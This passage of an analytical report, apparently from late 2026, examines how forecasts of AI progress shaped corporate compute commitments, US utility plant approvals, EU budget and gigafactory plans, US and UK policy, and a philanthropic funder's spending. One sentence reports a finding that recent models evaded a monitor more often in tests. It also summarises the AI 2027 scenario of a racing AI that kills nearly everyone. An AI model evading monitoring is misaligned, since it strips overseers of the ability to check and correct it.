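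*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as attributing the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Anthropic said the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year commitments. Without the non-cash charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It would also have broken even if the short-term compute had been about 11% cheaper, so either item was enough to explain the loss.

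*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it buys short-term compute "during periods of high demand" and intends to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. This does not establish that demand exceeded Anthropic's plans. Demand can be high without being higher than expected, and the example above shows why a company might plan from the start to rent part of what it needs.

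The timing does suggest that Anthropic was surprised. Its revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, and between May and October it made a series of deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, by Kahn's account, less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter alone. Much of the rest went to developing future models, so its researchers may have contributed to the shortage as much as its customers did.

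Anthropic's long-term compute commitments depend more clearly on a forecast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that they came to $895.4 billion in the filing of 2 November and $900.9 billion in another filing eight days later, with payments running to 2045 and about half due by the end of 2030. Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic needs yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending.

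Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the twelve months after September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's revenue over those months would be $193.6 billion if it kept growing at the third quarter's rate, but $81.7 billion if growth slowed. The payments would take about 37% of revenue in the first case and 87% in the second.

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments in the 2 November filing depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or come with a right to terminate. Nearly all of that money is due after September 2027, so cancelling those deals would do little to reduce the coming year's bills. The SpaceX contracts offer more flexibility, because either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. For its own dedicated data centres, Anthropic secures the buildings and power early and delays ordering chips until its needs are "more certain". This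 is sensible when the forecast is doubtful, because the company commits first to what takes longest to build.

Other companies would share the losses if the forecast proved much too high. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Landlords and lenders are paying for the buildings and machines because Anthropic has promised to rent them. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults, Dina reports. Some of the power deals last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases.

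In the filing of 2 November, Anthropic also made a forecast about AI itself, warning investors in a passage quoted by Rijo that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It listed this among the risks of buying its shares, and justified its spending on compute by the growth of its business. The two forecasts could conflict, because if AI progress is fast enough to make Anthropic hold back its models, as it did four weeks later, the company may find it harder to earn the revenue it needs to pay for its compute.

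### Georgia's new power plants

Unlike Anthropic's investors and suppliers, who chose to bet on its growth, households in Georgia had no choice when Georgia Power, the state's main electricity company, planned for the same boom. In early 2022 the company expected peak demand to grow by about 400 megawatts by the winter of 2030–31. In late 2023 it raised the forecast to 6,600 megawatts, and by 2025 it expected more than 8,000, mostly because of data centres. A megawatt is enough for several hundred homes, and a large data centre can use several hundred megawatts.

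On 19 December 2025 the Georgia Public Service Commission, the elected body that regulates Georgia Power, voted 5–0 to approve about 10,000 megawatts of new capacity from gas plants, batteries and purchased power. This would increase the company's total capacity by about half, and data centres would use around 80% of the addition. Construction alone would cost at least $16.3 billion. The commission's staff estimated that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including interest and the company's profit.

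The forecast is on record as a reason for the decision, because Georgia Power had to show the commission that it needed the plants, and the forecast was its main evidence. It covered electricity demand and included no assumption about AGI. Data centres could use all the new capacity even if AI got no better than it was in 2025, provided enough people used it. Some of the capacity could also sit idle after AGI arrived when predicted, if it ran on more efficient chips or in other states.

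Georgia Power produced the forecast and earns a regulated profit on what it builds, so it had a reason to prefer a high number. The commission's staff at first objected that much of the expected demand was speculative and recommended approving only part of the request, but then reached a settlement with the company that allowed nearly all of it. Politics may have affected the date of the vote. Two of the five commissioners had lost their seats to Democrats in November and were about to leave office, and opponents had asked the commission to wait for their successors.

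If the data centres aren't built, other customers could have to pay for the new capacity. If a quarter of it found no buyer and Georgia Power's 2.7 million customers had to cover that share of the $50 billion to $60 billion, each would pay about $4,600 to $5,600, or $10 to $12 a month for forty years. To try to prevent this, the commission has let Georgia Power set special terms since January 2025 for customers that use more than 100 megawatts, such as longer contracts and minimum bills. In the settlement the company also promised that revenue from large users would lower a typical household's bill by at least $8.50 a month from 2029 to 2031. But gas plants last for decades, so most of the payments would come after that promise expires.

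### One data centre on several lists

Critics of forecasts like Georgia Power's object that several utilities may be counting the same data centre. A developer often asks for power in several states and builds wherever it can get connected first. This is reasonable, because asking costs little compared with a year's delay.

Suppose a developer plans one 500-megawatt data centre and applies to utilities in Georgia, Ohio and Virginia. If each utility counts the project in full, their forecasts will include a total of 1,500 megawatts for it. If each instead gives it a one-in-three chance of being built in its area, the total will be the correct 500. Georgia Power discounts projects that may never be built, but to choose the right discount it would need to know where else each developer has applied, and developers have little reason to tell it.

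In May 2025 Joseph Dominguez, head of the power company Constellation Energy, told investors he thought forecasts of demand were overstated. He had a financial interest in saying so, because his company sells electricity from existing plants, which earn more if others build fewer new ones. Ohio provides better evidence that demand was overstated. In July 2025 its regulators required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The requests on AEP Ohio's list then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000.

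Some of the 17,000 megawatts that disappeared may have been real projects that went to a cheaper state, so the fall is not an exact measure of double counting. But it shows how much a forecast can depend on whether the people behind it have to pay if it is wrong. A regulator who asks for a financial commitment before approving a plant gets a better forecast and protects other customers if the demand doesn't appear.

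### A coal plant in Michigan

The US Department of Energy has cited electricity forecasts to justify keeping old plants open. On 23 May 2025 it used a law meant for emergencies to order the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was due to close eight days later, to stay available for another 90 days. It cited a summer assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. The assessment found that the region faced an elevated risk of shortages if demand was unusually high, but it covered only that summer and had little to do with AI.

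The department published its main forecast about AI in July, in a study of the national grid. It assumed that data centres would need another 50,000 megawatts by 2030 and that plants with about twice that capacity would close. It concluded that power cuts could rise from about 8 hours a year to more than 800. The 50,000 figure was a midpoint between several national estimates, so it should include less double counting than a total of the utilities' own lists.

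The study can't have caused the May order, because it appeared six weeks later. The department cited it when extending orders of this kind, and renewed the Campbell order in August and November. But the study's projection is for 2030 and assumes the closures that the orders were preventing, so it is weak support for a series of 90-day emergencies. In April, President Trump had already ordered the government to support coal and keep such plants running. The department would very probably have kept Campbell open without any forecast about data centres, and its use of the study looks "tactical" in Weiss's sense.

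The plant's owner, Consumers Energy, said keeping it open had cost a net $80 million by the end of September 2025. Federal regulators allowed the company to recover such costs from electricity customers across the northern and central parts of the Midwestern grid.

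## Governments that acted on or rejected short timelines, 2025–2026

The electricity forecasts behind Georgia's gas plants and Michigan's coal plant did not require a view on when AI would match people. In 2025, senior politicians in Europe and the United States began to discuss in public when this might happen. Von der Leyen used a predicted date to argue for a different kind of budget, while White House advisers argued that AGI was not coming soon.

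### A speech about the EU's next budget

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, delivered on 20 May 2025, von der Leyen (2025) set out what she wanted from the 2028–2034 budget. She complained that 90% of the current budget was allocated from the start and that less than 4% was set aside for adapting to events.

AI was her first example of why this was too rigid. When officials negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected it "already next year". She said nobody could predict where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, so that budget would have to "respond fast".

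The argument rests on past error and holds whichever date is right. If the forecast of 2026 also proved badly wrong, that would be another reason not to commit 90% of the money in advance.

Von der Leyen had been more careful in February, when she told a summit in Paris only that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By May she was saying "we expect" instead.

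The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission what the claim was based on. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually cited remarks by Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose companies all gain business if governments expect powerful AI soon.

Seventy-three scientists asked von der Leyen on 10 November 2025 to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). Their letter, reproduced on the Czech blog *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". More than 200 people had signed it within a week.

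According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios. This fairly describes the president's argument for flexibility, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "we expect".

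The Commission could have used a better source. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and, in January 2024, published a combined forecast of a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would outperform people at every task. "Approaching human reasoning" is an easier standard, so those dates are probably too late for what von der Leyen meant. But the survey would have given her a range, and a 10% chance by 2027 would have been enough to support a flexible budget.

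### What the forecast did to the budget

For months before the speech, the Commission had wanted a more flexible budget. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to review structure of multiannual financial framework* traces the idea to the budget commissioner's instructions of October 2024 and his appearance before the European Parliament in January 2025. The Commission repeated the idea in *The road to the next multiannual financial framework* (2025), published in the same week as the Paris speech.

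The formal proposal, the European Commission's *A dynamic EU Budget for the priorities of the future* (2025), followed in July. It asked for €1.98 trillion, with a larger share left unprogrammed and easier transfers between programmes. According to an accompanying Commission staff document, the proposal would cut the budget's main headings from seven to four and its programmes from 52 to 16. The chapter on flexibility bases its case on recent crises and a volatile world, not on AI timelines.

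The Commission therefore cited the forecast as a reason for a decision it had already made for other reasons. The forecast may have affected how much money the Commission wanted to leave unallocated, but no published document suggests that it did. Each percentage point of the proposal is worth about €20 billion. The speech used AI, along with storms, floods and heatwaves, to illustrate how little anyone can foresee.

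It is also unclear how much of the proposal will survive. António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, drafted a compromise worth 0.97% of the EU's national income. The Parliament's negotiators rejected it as too small, noting that the current budget had started at 1.11%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). A summit at the end of November 2026 ended without agreement, as Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports.

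### Gigafactories and a leap towards AGI

A forecast of AGI more plausibly influenced the EU's plans for computing. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, dated 9 April 2025, predicted that the next generation of leading models would "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". It made this prediction at the start of its case for *AI gigafactories*, data centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. The EU's best existing "AI factories", built around public supercomputers, had up to 25,000.

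The Commission wanted to raise €20 billion from public and private sources for up to five gigafactories. If all five were built, that would be €4 billion each, or about €40,000 per processor, not much more than the cost of a leading AI chip alone. The €20 billion was part of a larger effort, announced in Paris, to raise €200 billion for AI, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

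Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the plan turned American executives' speculation into policy. They are right that the forecast is in the document, which makes it a recorded reason. Shrishak works for the council that obtained the Commission's sources and had also signed the letter to von der Leyen.

However, according to the plan, the Commission had already announced the gigafactories in its January competitiveness strategy. The plan also gives reasons that don't depend on AGI, including Europe's reliance on foreign chips and its wish to compete with other powers. A government that expected only steady progress could have wanted more computing power for those reasons.

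The forecast probably affected the size of the sites most. In Paris, von der Leyen said that Europe should focus on using AI in its industries, which doesn't require training the world's largest models. Sites with 100,000 processors make sense mainly if Europe wants to train such models itself, and the plan justifies them by what the next generation of models will need.

The Commission's schedule suggests less conviction. In April 2025 it invited companies to express interest in the gigafactories and planned the official call for the end of the year. After twelve months the EU had 19 AI factories, but the gigafactories were still being planned, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. If the next generation of models had brought AGI, Europe would not yet have had a facility to train one.

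### Was 2026 a good forecast?

Von der Leyen gave no test for "approaching human reasoning", so her forecast can't be scored exactly. By the end of 2026, AI was well ahead of most people at some kinds of reasoning. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The company's model Claude had helped to find the proof. Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

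AI was weaker where there was no proof to check. In their August 2026 study *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, and the researchers estimated that people would score 77%.

Even so, the Commission said only "approach", and 2026 was a much better estimate than 2050. The scientists were right that the Commission had relied on interested parties, but their letter also called the claim inaccurate, which now looks wrong. Three executives were still not a good source, because people who always say that powerful AI is a year or two away will be right eventually, and a government that listens only to them can't tell when that will be.

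### AI 2027

The best-known short timeline in the United States came from outside the AI companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, describes the next few years month by month. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains AI systems that take over more and more of the company's research, and by the end of 2027 they are far more capable than people. In one of the two endings, the company slows down. In the other, it keeps racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

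AI 2027 draws on extrapolated trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped the first complete version and started again. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had written a shorter scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted $100 million training runs and chip export controls.

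Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as its authors' central estimate. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their *mode*, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ a lot. If someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% after that, the most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 25%, and the median is the end of 2029.

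The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, lengthened its timelines after publishing it, then shortened them in 2026. At the start of that year, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up. Three months later his median was mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the timelines slightly shorter again.

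### METR's time horizons

Much of the movement came from one set of measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and then has models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

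In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. *AI 2027* assumed that the doublings would keep getting faster, and so projected that by March 2027 AI might complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a person years.

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the doubling time of AI models' time horizons at about 3.6 months. The best public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If these tasks were comparable to the old ones, the rise from one hour to 27 would be almost five doublings in twenty months. At the old rate, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours.

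The difference between the two rates soon becomes very large:

| Date | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| March 2027 | 40 hours (a working week) | 58 hours (a week and a half) |
| November 2027 | 89 hours (about two weeks) | 270 hours (about seven weeks) |
| November 2028 | 290 hours (about seven weeks) | 2,700 hours (well over a working year) |

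Even at the faster rate, progress would lag far behind the *AI 2027* forecast. In March 2027 models would have a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks lasting a week and a half, and a lower chance at tasks lasting years. Kokotajlo's revised date of mid-2028 is much closer to the trend.

The table gives little information about work whose results are hard to check, and a person still has to find the errors of a model that fails half the time. Still, an official planning a law or a weapons programme for 2028 would want to know which column is right. No government decision is known to have depended on METR's figures, although they are more useful for such planning than most timelines because METR revises them with every new generation of models.

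### Readers in Washington

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior politician known to have read *AI 2027*. He told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it and worried about the subject, in an interview published the same week as von der Leyen's budget speech. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

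Vance is known to have read the scenario, but there is little sign that it changed anything. He had told the Paris summit in February that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The administration's AI Action Plan, published two months after the interview, also concentrated on building data centres, removing regulations and staying ahead of China. Vance's answer to Douthat suggests a reason for this, since the scenario depicts a race with China as one of the main dangers but a reader can just as easily take it as a reason to race.

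Members of Congress have also mentioned the scenario, and they have heard similar forecasts directly from the companies. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that he expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months.

Congress then addressed AGI explicitly in the annual defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI by April 2026. The committee must assess, among other things, the technologies that might lead to AGI and rival countries' efforts to develop it, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

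The provision shows that lawmakers thought AGI plausible enough to plan for, but not whose forecast persuaded them. Its only link to *AI 2027* is timing. A committee also takes so few resources that it would be worth having at almost any probability of AGI.

### Marcus's charge

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, thinks short timelines had far more influence than this. In 2025, when Kokotajlo moved his estimates to later dates, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built "our entire national policy" around an idea unsupported by sound analysis. He thought the White House was taking its cues from podcasts that had promoted *AI 2027* and had refused to let him reply.

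The two best-known officials in charge of AI policy did not believe that AGI was close, as they should have if Marcus were right. In August 2025 David Sacks, the president's chief adviser on AI and a host of *All-In*, the first podcast on Marcus's list, wrote on X that the "doomer" forecasts of a rapid take-off had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were close in ability and that no company's AI was improving itself and leaving the rest behind. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser whom Marcus cites as annoyed by the scenario, wrote the same month that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction.

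The administration's policies also don't fit well with the charge that it built them around AGI. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A government that had built its policy around AGI would probably have adopted something similar. Instead, the administration's main measures were faster permits for data centres, lighter regulation and more exports. It defended them mostly by pointing to jobs, economic growth and competition with China, arguments that would still apply if AGI were thirty years away.

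Marcus's charge is better supported when he extends it to the economy, since Zuckerberg's spending did depend partly on the chance of early superintelligence. Marcus's forecast now looks doubtful. He wrote that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and that Kokotajlo had come to think it unlikely this decade. Within months, Kokotajlo was moving his estimates earlier again. By November 2026, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI possible as soon as 2027.

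### Did longer timelines shape American policy?

The White House's advisers expected AGI later, and their view might have changed policy in the opposite direction, most likely on chip exports. An AI chip is useful for perhaps five years. If decisive AI systems arrive within that time, every chip sold to China could help it build one. If they take fifteen years, today's chips will be obsolete by then, and it matters more which country's technology the world is used to.

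In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, after blocking those sales in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell enough to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the much more powerful H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Sacks's post came between these two decisions, so it can't have caused the first, though he may have held the view earlier. He had favoured wider exports since at least May, so a belief in slow progress was convenient for him. The sales also had other strong causes: Huang had lobbied for them, Washington needed rare-earth metals from China, and Trump liked the revenue. No public document gives a timeline as a reason for either decision. The view that AGI was distant probably made the sales easier to defend, but they would very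 likely have gone ahead without it.

Regulation offers a clearer test because one proposal specified a time period. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters mainly wanted to spare companies from fifty sets of rules. But a ten-year ban makes sense only if Congress acts in time or no problem arises that only the states are ready to handle.

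Opponents attacked that assumption. Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill without noticing the clause, said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Some opponents cited uncertainty about AI progress, but most senators talked more about protecting children, artists and the rights of states. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, also citing conflicting rules and competition with China.

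The administration did intervene forcefully in 2026, but over what models could already do. By mid-June, American authorities had forced Anthropic on national security grounds to block access to its latest models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. The article links the concern to Mythos and its hacking skills. In response, von der Leyen told G7 leaders, with Amodei present, that Europeans should be able to use the best models safely.

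This was plausibly a missed decision. *AI 2027* had described AI systems with dangerous hacking skills a year earlier, the vice president had read it, and Congress could have passed rules for testing and releasing such models without imposing much of a burden. Preparing would have been worthwhile even if the scenario was unlikely, though officials had some reason to distrust it because its authors were moving their dates later during 2025. Without rules, the government had to improvise when the models arrived.

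### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be near a tipping point after which it would improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*.

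Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The forecast is a reason stated in the announcement, and it is more specific than the fears Sunak expressed before the 2023 Bletchley summit. It is still vaguer than a good forecast would be. "Near" could mean six months or five years, Burnham gave no probability, and people disagree about how little human direction there must be before AI counts as improving itself.

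As with Sunak, there is an obvious political motive. The presidency gives Britain a year of attention, and Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, named the compact after his city. But other evidence pointed the same way. Anthropic announced its pause in releases the same day. A few days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that recent ones evaded a monitor more often in tests. Ministers may have known of these results before publication, but there is no public evidence that they did.

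Burnham's approach is harder to reconcile with his forecast. In September a parliamentary committee had called for a British law on AI, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. If METR's recent trend continued until the end of his G20 year, models could by then handle tasks about twelve times as long as when he spoke, and Britain might only be starting a bill that would take many more months to pass.

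There is a case for agreeing on international principles before passing a British law. The companies with the strongest models are American or Chinese, so a British law could control what they sell in Britain but not what they train elsewhere. A company might also respond by releasing its models in Britain later, or not at all. And countries can agree on principles quickly. Sunak announced his summit in June 2023, and countries signed a declaration by November.

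That declaration was not binding, however, and the Manchester Compact may not be either. Britain could also draft a bill while it negotiates. Drafting takes few resources, and ministers could leave the bill unused if the tipping point turned out to be far away. A government that expected AI to start improving itself within a year or two would have good reason to begin now. The delay therefore suggests either that Burnham thinks the tipping point is further off than he implied or that the forecast has so far affected his diplomacy more than his legislation.

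## Funders that spent faster as timelines shortened, 2025–2026

Funders that come to expect powerful AI sooner can act on that faster than governments can, because they don't need a law or treaty to spend money. Coefficient Giving, which made AI a priority in 2016 when it was called Open Philanthropy, sharply increased its spending on both AI and global health in 2026 and gave shorter timelines as a reason for each increase.

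### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (attracting and training people to work on the problem) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking, evidently its president, Emily Oehlsen, published these figures in September 2026 in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

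Oehlsen's first reason for spending faster was shorter timelines. Many experts had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and Oehlsen's own timelines had shortened too, largely because of what AI could already do and how fast the leading companies' revenue was growing. The second reason was that many new donors might soon arrive. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

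Oehlsen added that most of the work would be worth doing even under long timelines. If a grant is worth making whether transformative AI comes in 2029 or 2045, a shorter forecast affects when the funder makes it more than whether it does.

These stated reasons are hard to separate. Coefficient Giving was also giving more to biosecurity, global health and farm animals, so part of the growth came from having more to spend. But its AI grants grew faster than the rest, rising by 109% in 2025 while its total giving rose by over 50%.

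Even that difference need not reflect shorter timelines. Grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million to $157 million in 2025, accounting for about three fifths of the overall increase. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger explained this rise by saying that better models had made safety experiments more practical and that researchers now lacked money and people more than promising lines of research. A funder whose timelines had not changed could have increased its grants for the same reasons.

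Berger's timelines had shortened, though. Berger, who had spent most of his career on global health, wrote in March 2026 that people with short timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had. At the start of each of the last few years, he had half expected progress to slow down, and it never did. He admitted in a footnote that extrapolating like this can also drive bubbles.

In the same letter, he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. His staff had to choose between enlarging existing grants and helping to start new organisations, which takes far more staff time per dollar. Six months later, the funder expected its AI giving to almost triple.

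A project that spring to speed up grantmaking had changed the funder's procedure, so that a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million to help him set up an institute for AI safety. It also made much larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

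When Cotra's timelines shortened in 2022, the obstacle to spending faster was finding and assessing enough good grants. Larger grants and quicker approvals make that easier, so they probably allowed the forecast to affect spending in a way it could not four years earlier. Oehlsen still described staff time as the main constraint.

In 2025 Claire Zabel, who had worked at Coefficient Giving for years, started a team there to find and carry out projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI came soon (Coefficient Giving, *Claire Zabel*). The funder's other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across different arrival dates. A funder confident that transformative AI was at least twenty years away would have had little reason to create Zabel's team.

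### A billion dollars for GiveWell's recommendations

The global health decision is easier to analyse because Coefficient Giving ranked its reasons. In December 2025 it committed $175 million for 2026 to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), its giving was growing because the assets of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had risen by about half in two years and Good Ventures wanted to spend faster. Coefficient Giving did not list AI timelines among its reasons.

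On 23 July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised the commitment to $1 billion. It wrote that it did so mainly because it expected much more future funding for global health, from Good Ventures and others. It gave the continued rapid advance of AI as a secondary reason and Good Ventures' long-standing preference for spending faster as the third.

The first reason is also partly a forecast about AI. Coefficient Giving said that much of the expected money depended on "some extremely volatile assets", which it did not name. In an interview that September, Berger discussed the planned share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI, which by one estimate would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. He said that if the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, it would be about $40 billion, or four to five Gates Foundations (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy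 boom*). But this forecast is about the value of AI companies, which could be worth a great deal without building anything like AGI.

The second reason does depend on a timeline. If people manage transformative AI safely, it could make the world much richer. Governments and families in poor countries could then pay for vaccines and bed nets themselves, or cheaper medicine could make some of them unnecessary, and a dollar of aid would do less good than it does now. The sooner this might happen, the stronger the case for spending the money before it does. Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the global health work, wrote that they had different timelines, but they could still agree on spending faster.

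### The best speed for a fixed pot

A simple model shows how much timelines can affect how fast a funder should spend. Suppose a funder has money *W*, and spending *c* in a year does ln(*c*) of good, so each doubling adds the same amount. Each year there is a chance *h* that later giving loses its purpose, either because the world no longer needs it or because of a catastrophe. Spending planned for *t* years ahead therefore has probability (1 − *h*)^*t* of being useful.

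In the best plan, the funder can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. The last dollar spent in a year does 1/*c* of good, so (1 − *h*)^*t* / *c* must be the same in every year, which means that spending has to shrink by a share *h* each year. If the first year's spending is *c*₀, all the years together add up to *c*₀/*h*. Since that total must equal the pot,

*c*₀ = *hW*

The funder should therefore spend a share *h* of whatever is left, every year. For a pot of $1 billion that earns no interest:

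| | *h* = 5% | *h* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until giving loses its purpose | 13.5 years | 3.1 years |
| Spending in the first year | $50 million | $200 million |
| Spending in the fifth year | $41 million | $82 million |
| Left after five years | $774 million | $328 million |

Interest would not change the first year's figures. A higher interest rate makes waiting more rewarding but also makes the funder richer, and with logarithmic returns to spending the two effects cancel out.

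The best rate of spending depends heavily on the assumption that returns are logarithmic, which means that doubling a year's spending halves the value of the next dollar. At *h* = 20%, the best first-year spending would be $360 million if doubling reduced that value by only 29%, and $106 million if doubling reduced it by 75%. Coefficient Giving thinks returns diminish more slowly for GiveWell's recommendations than for its own global health grants, which makes GiveWell's recommendations a better place to spend quickly.

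The model also assumes that later giving either keeps its full value or loses all of it. For global health, *h* should be well below the yearly chance of transformative AI. If that chance were 20%, but transformative AI had only a one-in-four chance of soon ending the need for aid, *h* would be 5% and the funder should spend $50 million. A reader of *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* pointed out that the poorest countries might not feel the effects for years. The reader also thought that saving a life might become more valuable because the people saved could live longer and better with the new technology, which is another reason to save lives now.

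GiveWell has used a number much like *h* to value benefits that arrive years after a grant, allowing for a 1.4% chance each year that some large change would prevent them. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that this is too low given AI, and tries 3% and 5% instead. At 1.4%, a benefit twenty years away keeps 75% of its value, but at 5% it keeps only 36%. Shorter timelines can therefore change which programmes look best as well as how fast to fund them.

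The model fits grants for AI safety better, because much of that work would be too late once transformative AI arrived. More detailed models produce similar results. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* recommends spending up to 3% a year if the median date for AGI is 2050, and 5% a year if it is a decade away. The formula above gives 6.7% for a ten-year median. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) concluded that funders of work on AI risk should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, those funders were spending at most 3%. However, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* finds that small changes in the probability of short timelines barely alter the best schedule.

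### What the timeline added

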